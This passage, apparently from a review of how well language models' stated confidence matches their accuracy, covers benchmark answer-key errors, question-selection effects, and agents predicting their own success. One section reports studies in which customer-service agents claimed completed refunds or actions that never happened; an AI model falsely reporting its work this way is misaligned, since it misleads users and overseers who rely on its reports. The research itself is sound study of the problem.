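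Wrong answer keys cannot explain the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers traced 15 of these to grader errors, 13 to the person's mistakes and 28 to real problems with the questions, such as two reputable sources giving different dates. They estimated that about 3% of the questions have such problems, which would lower measured accuracy by at most 3 points.

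That estimate may be too low for the hardest questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and balanced the topics. They then dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. In the earlier steps they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which are more likely to have a faulty key.

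Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when Haas and colleagues removed the doubtful questions, and to 58.4 when they set an acceptable range for numerical answers. To keep the test hard, they then discarded 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. If Gemini's average confidence had stayed the same throughout, the corrections would have made it look about 4 points less overconfident, and the last step would then have made it look about 3 points more overconfident.

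### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects. Models are told to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence. If a reply gives no confidence, o3-mini has to record 100%, so a reply that declines to answer usually counts as an error at full confidence. ConfidenceBench, by contrast, counts such replies as random guesses at 25%.

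Phan and colleagues report root mean square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which applies the same measure to proofs that a verifier accepts or rejects, gives the formula:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N} \big( \text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k) \big)^2}$$

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins it is never smaller than ECE. For the model in the first section's worked example, RMS calibration error is 0.158 and ECE is 0.14. The square of RMS calibration error is the calibration part of the Brier score.

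The 2025 rows below come from Phan and colleagues. The 2026 rows are Scale AI's figures of 1 May 2026, as listed in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*:

| Model | Year of result | Helped select the questions | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025 | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
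| o1 | 2025 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | 2025 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 2025 | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 2025 | No | 13.4% | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | No | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | No | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | No | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | No | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | No | 24.4% | 67 |

Much of the improvement comes from better answers. Accuracy rose by 42 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and calibration error fell by 37, so higher accuracy can account for the whole change. OpenAI's models probably also became more cautious, since calibration error fell by 45 points between o1 and GPT-5.4 Pro while accuracy rose by 36. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus RMS calibration error, so GPT-5.4 Pro's mean confidence was at most 82%.

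Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, ranks models by accuracy, though it describes calibration error as an important measure. Its overview of Diamond, a newer version of the exam, lists a top score of 60.6 and a score of 53.2 for Gemini 4 Argon, but gives no calibration errors.

Phan and colleagues call high calibration error "indicative of confabulation/hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error and hallucination are different things. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it invents every answer, and the largest possible calibration error if every answer is right.

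### How many of the exam's answers are wrong?

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its AI agent and outside experts found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50% (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of checked questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

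Phan and colleagues found lower rates. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in their final audit of 200 questions, and with about 18% in a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions. These audits used several reviewers and let the question's author reply. When one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, the rate rose from 18% to 25%. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's result therefore comes from how an error is defined. The exam's organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to feedback.

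The most thorough correction so far is *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026). Domain experts checked each question and its answer key, with repeated attempts by AI models as additional evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions affected only the printed explanation, which is not used in grading.

One corrected question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The task was to give the share of tokens the second model would accept if both models were the same. The original answer was less than 1, because chips introduce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. A model that applied the algorithm correctly would have been justified in answering 1 with high confidence, but its answer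 would have counted as a confident error under the original key.

They tested recent models on the text-only questions before and after the changes. The right-hand columns include only questions where they had changed the question or the key:

| Model | Accuracy, all | RMS error, all | Accuracy, changed only | RMS error, changed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
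| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

(The paper also lists Qwen3-Max, but its original accuracies are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5 in both sets, which suggests a copying error.)

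For five of these six models, the accuracy gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, so Zhai and colleagues must have changed about a quarter of the text-only questions in ways that affect grading. Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, nearly as much as accuracy rose, as expected if the old keys had rejected right answers and the models' confidence stayed the same. Calibration error was still between 32 and 63 points after the corrections, so wrong keys explain only a small part of the overconfidence.

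The corrected accuracies may be slightly too high. AI models helped identify faulty questions and propose repairs, so where experts were unsure, the new answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give. However, some keys for the 689 uncertain questions are probably wrong too, which lowers measured accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues also looked at questions with faulty wording, such as a missing condition. When they repaired the wording, the models' mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, so the flaws had lowered it somewhat. A wrong answer key could not have this effect, because the models never see the key.

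### Choosing questions that models fail

Phan and colleagues accepted a question with a short written answer only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all got it wrong. If a question was text-only, two other versions of o1 also had to get it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right. This filtering raises measured overconfidence.

Selecting only the questions that a model fails raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong keys. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key. It fails 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so wrong keys rise from 5% of the submitted questions to 21% of the selected ones. Ríos also links the errors in the exam to this selection method.

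The second effect, which comes from selecting questions that models got wrong, occurs even if every answer key is right. When a calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is wrong on a fifth of its answers. If an exam includes only that fifth, the model scores zero and appears 80 points overconfident. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made over 70,000 attempts to produce about 13,000 questions that the models answered wrongly. If each attempt was a separate question, a model used in the selection could have been right on as many as 81% of them. If it had stated 81% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated over all attempts but 81 points overconfident on the selected questions. The models' accuracy over all attempts was probably much lower, but this extreme case comes so close to the measured calibration errors of 83 to 89 points that those errors alone are weak evidence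 about the four models' calibration.

Models that took no part in the selection are affected too, if they tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each have accuracy $a$, and let $\varphi$ be the correlation between their successes. On the questions that the first model fails, the second has an accuracy of

$$a\,(1-\varphi)$$

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found an average correlation of 0.43 among six recent models on finance questions. If two models are each 80% accurate overall, that correlation implies that the second is only 46% accurate on questions the first gets wrong. If the second model still states 80% confidence on those questions, it looks 34 points overconfident. After provisional regrading, the correlation dropped to 0.21, which would give an accuracy of 63% and a gap of 17 points. Models that give the same right answer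 to a question with a faulty key are marked wrong together, so wrong keys also make models look more alike than they are.

A model that can judge difficulty well would lower its confidence on such questions, narrowing the gap. The main defence of the exam as a test of calibration is that its questions look hard and a model can detect this. SimpleQA used a weaker filter, which required only one of four answers from OpenAI models to be wrong. Both exams consist mostly of hard questions, where the hard-easy effect leads to overconfidence in any case.

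### Six models search a folder of finance documents

Exams give a model only the question. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, tested models on a task closer to office work, in which they had to search for the answer in a folder of invented company reports, credit memos, committee minutes and similar documents. One question was whether a fund could add to an investment, which depended on the fund's current value and on a clause in its rules.

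Six models answered 41 questions three times in each of two conditions. In the easier condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the harder one it also held many others. The models could run searches and programs, and they had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had relied on.

In the easier condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 answers at 90 or above. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, but the grader marked only 82.9% as right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 put 97 answers in that range and was within a point of perfect calibration there. The table gives the confidence gap in points, from the easier to the harder condition. The last column combines the published averages for all confidence ranges:

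| Model | Answers at 90–100 | Gap at 90–100 | Gap, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 123 → 118 | +15.6 → +17.0 | +15.6 → +18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 122 → 103 | +14.7 → +19.4 | +14.7 → +21.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 104 → 101 | +12.0 → +19.2 | +12.7 → +20.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 → 76 | −0.8 → +0.6 | +5.4 → +11.1 |
| Fable 5 | 97 → 81 | −0.3 → +4.6 | +2.3 → +7.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 → 85 | +1.9 → +1.3 | +2.0 → +7.8 |

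In the top confidence range, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and Muse Spark stated an average confidence of 97% or more, while the other three models averaged between 93% and 95% and were more accurate. But results from the top range alone make those three look better calibrated than they are. When stated confidence was between 80% and 89%, Fable 5 was right only 65% of the time in both conditions, and Qwen was right on 5 of 13 answers in the easier condition.

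Fable 5's results in the harder condition are also less comparable with the other models' results. It used up its search budget on 55% of the questions and then had to answer with what it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget on 20% of the questions, and the other models hardly ever did.

Sánchez also gave five of these models a short quiz on reading charts, which was easy for most of them. Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time with a mean confidence of 89.3%, so it was underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same accuracy, and its stated confidence of 97.9% closely matched it. But it stated almost the same confidence on the finance questions, where its accuracy was 14 points lower.

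### What regrading changed

The grader accepted an answer only if it contained the key or a listed variant, so it rejected equivalents such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million" and dates in an unlisted format. Accepting such equivalents turned 46 rejections into passes, about 3% of all answers.

Sánchez then reviewed 84 answers without seeing which model had written them or how the grader had marked them. Sánchez confirmed all 39 verdicts on which the original grader and an automated regrader had agreed, and 30 of the 34 that the regrader had changed from fail to pass. Two of the 41 questions were defective. The answer key for a third question required information the question did not ask for. Only 12 of the 36 answers to that question passed, all from three models that happened to include the information, so the faulty key alone created a difference between models.

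Regrading had a large effect on the study's most striking figure, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. Under the original grading, 167 wrong answers in the harder condition came with a stated confidence, and 120 of them (72%) were at 80% or above. Under a provisional regrading by AI, the share fell to about 50%. The number of confident errors is more informative than this share. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 95% makes all its errors at 95%, so the share alone does not measure overconfidence. The six models gave 659 answers at 80% or above in this condition, with a mean confidence of 94.7%, so well-calibrated models would have gotten about 35 of them wrong.

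Sánchez does not give the number of confident errors after regrading, but the two shares set an upper limit. If regrading only removed answers from the list of wrong ones, it must have removed at least 73 of the 120 confident errors to bring the share down to 50%, leaving at most about 47. So the original grading shows more than three times as many confident errors as expected from a well-calibrated model, while the regrading shows at most about a third more. The true number may be a little higher because the regrader was sometimes too lenient.

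The study has other limits. With 41 questions, a model's accuracy has a margin of error of at least 7 or 8 points either way, and repeating each question three times adds less information than new questions would. After Sánchez removed the two defective questions, only Qwen and Gemini were clearly less accurate in the harder condition. Sánchez ran the study and reviewed the grading alone, and used Fable 5, one of the tested models, to help with the analysis and writing. Toryx also has a commercial interest in the result. Sánchez argues that users should check answers against sources instead of relying on stated confidence. The next step is to test a system that links answers to their sources.

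The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence stays within a narrow range still holds, because it does not depend on the answer key. The model was probably also overconfident in the easier condition, though less so than its graded score suggests. The grader rejected 21 of its answers, while its stated confidence corresponded to about two errors. Even if six of the rejections were due to defective questions and another four to wording, 11 errors remain. The evidence does not support a ranking of the six models, and Sánchez does not offer one.

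## Agents that predict their own success

The models that searched finance documents took many steps but rated a single answer at the end. Other agents repair programs, change bookings or configure servers, and their users need to know how likely the whole sequence of actions is to reach its goal. Users often need this estimate before the work begins, when there is nothing to inspect.

An agent's probability of completing a task can't be calculated from the chances of the individual steps alone. Multiplying them, as the multi-step prompt of Xiong and colleagues did, ignores any connection between errors in different steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds.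 In both cases 50% is a perfectly calibrated estimate for each step, and the product is 25%. Real agents also retry failed commands, so a failed step need not make the task fail. In most studies, researchers therefore ask for the overall probability directly.

An agent's chance of success also depends on its tools. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 software tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, but 24 when it had to write each solution in one go, with at most two tries. A model that doesn't know which tools it will have must also guess that when it predicts its success.

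### One hundred coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of change requests for real software projects. A typical solution changes 107 lines in four files, and tests check whether it works. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task.

A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before and after the work. It could read the project's files and history but not run or change any code. Before the work it had only the task and the existing code, and afterward it also had the finished patch (the proposed changes). Kaddour and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues on whether models can tell which questions they will answer correctly. Because the estimating agent starts afresh, the test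 after the work resembles the self-probing prompt of 2023.

The researchers also tried a different review prompt after the work, which told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The means for the estimates before the work and for the bug search come from adding the published gaps to the success rates:

| Model (true success rate) | Estimate | Mean | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
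| GPT-5.2 Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After, ordinary review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, bug search | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After, ordinary review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | After, bug search | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
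| | After, ordinary review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug search | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

With 100 tasks, the true success rates have a margin of error of about 9 points, far less than the gaps of 34 to 55 points after an ordinary review. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates of success for failed tasks were at least 70%.

One possible cause is that models favour their own work, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for answers in a conversation. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, which suggests that those patches were better or looked better. All four averages were far above the true success rate.

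### Reading the finished patch did not help

In this study, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it for all three models, although seeing the patch should help a reviewer tell successes from failures. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely, however. GPT's run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. If the timing made no difference, the earlier estimates would still have the higher AUROC for all three models about one time in eight, and more often if the same tasks mislead all three. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch did not visibly help than that it did harm.

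Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts agents from how hard the task is. An estimate made before the work can reflect only the task's difficulty, while a later one can also reflect the quality of the attempt, which agents seem to be worse at judging. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separated the two skills by comparing several attempts at the same task. After training on the outcomes of its own attempts, a small agent in a simulated household could tell from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained much harder.

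Stronger models do have some of this second skill. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, collected 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B at each of 100 command-line tasks, and asked models to rate each attempt. A random attempt passed 42.0% of the time. The attempt Qwen itself rated highest passed 54.2% of the time, and the one the much stronger GLM-5.2 rated highest passed 64.6%. Choosing a passing attempt whenever there was one would have given 85.0%.

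### Forecasts on easier and harder tasks

SWE-bench Pro is hard, and hard questions make models look overconfident. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to estimate their chance of success on 93 easier tasks from SWE-bench Lite before attempting them. Suvarna and colleagues did the same with two sets of command-line tasks. In the table, each pair gives the mean estimate and the actual success rate. The first three rows combine two studies with different prompts, and the harder set used the Codex version of GPT-5.2. For the last three rows, the mean estimates are again the published gaps added to the success rates.

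| Model | Harder tasks | Easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70%, 35% | 63%, 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99%, 22% | 93%, 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64%, 27% | 77%, 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77%, 62% | 86%, 73% |
| Tmax-9B | 56%, 32% | 77%, 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63%, 22% | 80%, 42% |

GPT-5.2 was underconfident by 17 points on the easier coding tasks, where it gave a lower estimate than the Codex version gave on the harder ones. Claude's estimate was 13 points higher on the easier coding tasks than on the harder ones, while its success rate was 54 points higher. On the command-line tasks, estimates matched difficulty much more closely. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set by nearly as much as their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points.

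A model's prediction can still be far off for a particular task. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success on one command-line task about authentication. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected Llama, GPT and Claude models' forecasts of their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a failure after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake". Most models' forecasts distinguished successes from failures better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

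Models both underestimate and overestimate the effort a task will take. In Fradkin and Krishnan's test, GPT-5.2 predicted it would use about 2,900 tokens per task but used about 25,000. *AgentTime* (2026) asked newer models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, and most forecasts were too long: 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

### Doubts during the work

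Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when an agent had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps:

| Model (true success rate) | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex (35%) | 67% → 63% → 47% | 0.32 → 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87% → 80% → 67% | 0.65 → 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.64 → 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58% → 37% → 17% | 0.31 → 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.62 → 0.52 → 0.52 |

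Confidence fell on 97% of the tasks for Claude and 71% for GPT, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". It fell by about the same amount whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, though Claude's fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Claude's ECE still improved, because its average confidence moved closer to its true success rate. Gemini is a partial exception, since its confidence became better at distinguishing successes from failures (its AUROC rose to 0.64).

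Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in other Claude models. They tested ten models, counting some twice, with and without reasoning, on 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which improved discrimination at first. Their confidence then gradually rose on the other tasks too, and discrimination fell below its starting level. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

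The difference may come from who gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished record to a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion, which may make an unfinished repair look worse than it is. The tasks and models also differed, so neither direction of error is likely to hold for agents in general.

Confidence also fell in agents that searched the web for a long time. According to *Last Step Matters* (2026), their mean confidence had dropped to 65% by the end, but they were still overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. Their early confidence was a weak predictor of failure.

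Because long attempts often fail, an agent's confidence during a task can be compared with a simple prediction based on how long the attempt has run. In Hathidara's recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86 in three simulated environments. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found overconfidence late in the tasks, which did not show up when they pooled estimates from all stages.

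### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The review prompt that told the agent to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52, because the agent explored more of the code.

One task was to make search in Open Library, an online book catalogue, return an additional identifier for each book. The proposed patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer found this consistent with how the program handled other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and noticed that the code assembling each search result would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

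A single case cannot show that the prompt adds information. When most patches fail, anything that makes a reviewer more pessimistic improves calibration, even if it lowers every estimate by the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the bug search lowered the estimates for good and bad patches:

| Model | Reduction, patches that passed | Reduction, patches that failed | p-value of the difference |
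|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered all of GPT's estimates. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, and their AUROC rose, but with so few successes both differences could be due to chance.

GPT's estimates could have become calibrated without a second review. Platt scaling is a correction that converts each stated confidence $c$ into a new one using two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted on tasks with known outcomes:

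$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + b)}}$$

The formula lowered ECE to 0.01 when applied to GPT's ordinary reviews. When the original estimates contain little information, the best $a$ is close to zero, and the formula gives every task nearly the same estimate, close to the overall success rate. Saying 35% for every patch, like saying 75% for every answer in the first section's example, keeps ECE close to zero because the stated confidence matches the success rate. But every good patch ties with every bad one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

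This constant forecast would still have beaten every estimate in the study on the Brier score. It would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the agents' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The agents' estimates contained a little information about which patches would pass, but their overestimation worsened the scores far more than this information improved them.

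Correcting a model's overall level of confidence requires knowing its success rate on similar tasks. A correction fitted on SWE-bench Pro would lower GPT-5.2's estimates on the easier tasks, where they were already too low. Fradkin and Krishnan instead told each model its past success rate and confidence gap. Average ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but the models remained poor at predicting which tasks they would fail.

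### When failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues turned their Python tasks into contracts that a model could accept or decline. If it accepted, it gained $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Each of 512 sequences contained nine contracts, and the model could see its earlier decisions, programs and results. Half the tasks were ones that all the original models had solved, and the rest were ones that none had.

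If a model accepts a share $h$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it cannot, its expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

Accepting every task earns nothing on average, and perfect judgement earns 50 cents. A model can earn more by accepting fewer tasks, without getting better at telling which ones it can solve. Suppose it accepts 90% of the solvable tasks and 80% of the others, for a profit of 5 cents. If its estimates follow a bell curve for each kind of task, these figures correspond to an AUROC of 0.62. With the same estimates and a higher threshold, it could accept 59% of the solvable tasks and 41% of the others and earn about 9 cents.

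By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reduced its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after repeated failures.

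The models' decisions were fairly consistent with their estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far and looked in each group for a threshold estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. One threshold per group predicted nearly all decisions. The models therefore lost money mainly because their estimates were too high, and a better decision rule applied to the same estimates would not have identified the unreliable ones.

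The researchers went further and worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold $p$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If $u(w)$ is the value of having earned $w$ dollars, then

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

and therefore

$$p\,[u(w+1) - u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w) - u(w-1)]$$

A threshold of 50% means that gaining a dollar and losing a dollar matter equally. At 70%, losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models' thresholds implied this kind of caution.

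The second equation guarantees that every $u$ rises with profit for any threshold between 0% and 100%, since a positive step in $u$ on one side requires a positive step on the other. Barkan and colleagues count this rise as evidence of rationality, but the real evidence is the consistent thresholds, which also have weaknesses. The models wrote the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so they could easily make the two agree, and nearly any low threshold fits a model that accepts almost every contract. The apparent caution may also come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they were not confident about.

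Underconfidence can be expensive as well. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which a model names the lowest payment it would accept for a task, given a $2 penalty for failure. Leaving aside the small cost of tokens, a model that gives itself a chance $p$ breaks even at

$$b = \frac{2(1-p)}{p}$$

It wins the task if a random price between $0 and $1 is above $b$, and receives that price if it succeeds. Three bidders that all succeed 80.6% of the time, but give different constant estimates, would do as follows:

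| Stated chance | Lowest acceptable price | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (GPT-5.2's mean) | $1.17 | 0% | $0 |
| 81% (true rate) | $0.48 | 52% | $0.11 |
| 93% (Gemini 3 Pro's mean) | $0.15 | 85% | $0.06 |

In the actual simulation, where estimates varied between tasks, GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and Gemini won 84.6%. The paper reports that Gemini earned the most, $0.30 per task. This figure seems to leave out the penalty for failed tasks, which would have cost Gemini about $0.33 per task if its failure rate on the tasks it won matched its overall rate. With the penalty included, Gemini's overconfidence probably cost it money.

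### Reporting success after a failure

Many agents report that the work is done without giving a probability that they succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 45% of the failures with airline customers and 47% of those with retail customers, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that did not appear in the database.

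With telecom customers, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the result, for example by looking at the phone. This may have prevented false reports, but the tasks differed in other ways too.

Having another model read the conversation did not reliably catch false reports. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The judges gave much higher completion scores to conversations with confident closing phrases, whether or not the agent had done the work. A simple classifier trained on the words in past conversations reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks.

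Agents also often act when they should do nothing. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run on a set of coding tasks, although only 44% of the patches passed the tests. When the researchers gave four models code in which the bug was already fixed, all four still edited it in most of their 50 runs.

### Would the same analysis come out the same way again?

Unlike a software patch, which can be tested, a data analysis often has no known right answer. Researchers can still measure whether its conclusion stays the same after small changes that should not matter. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Codex to use each of 11 datasets to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0, a strong no, to 100, a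 strong yes.

The researchers repeated each analysis 100 times with irrelevant columns added, column names changed or a leading remark in the question. They ran another 100 analyses on data with every column shuffled, which destroys any real relationship. For each of the 11 datasets, at least one run on the real data favoured "yes", but only five datasets supported that answer consistently and gave results clearly different from those on the shuffled data.

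A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual shares was 0.34 for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, but the actual shares must spread much more widely when the answers differ, because some runs are among the most positive and others among the least. An agent that always answered 50 would be about right on average but, like one that always predicted success, would not identify the unusual runs.

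## How training creates and reduces overconfidence

Almost every model discussed so far had been through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the probabilities that a large model computes for the options of a multiple-choice question are usually well calibrated. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models at this stage to state their confidence as a percentage, they found that the answers were not well calibrated. Post-training tends to make the computed probabilities less well calibrated and to raise stated confidence, though newer training methods can lower stated confidence again.

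### Calibration before post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These models had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. For the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, even on hard logic questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The match generally improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

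Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

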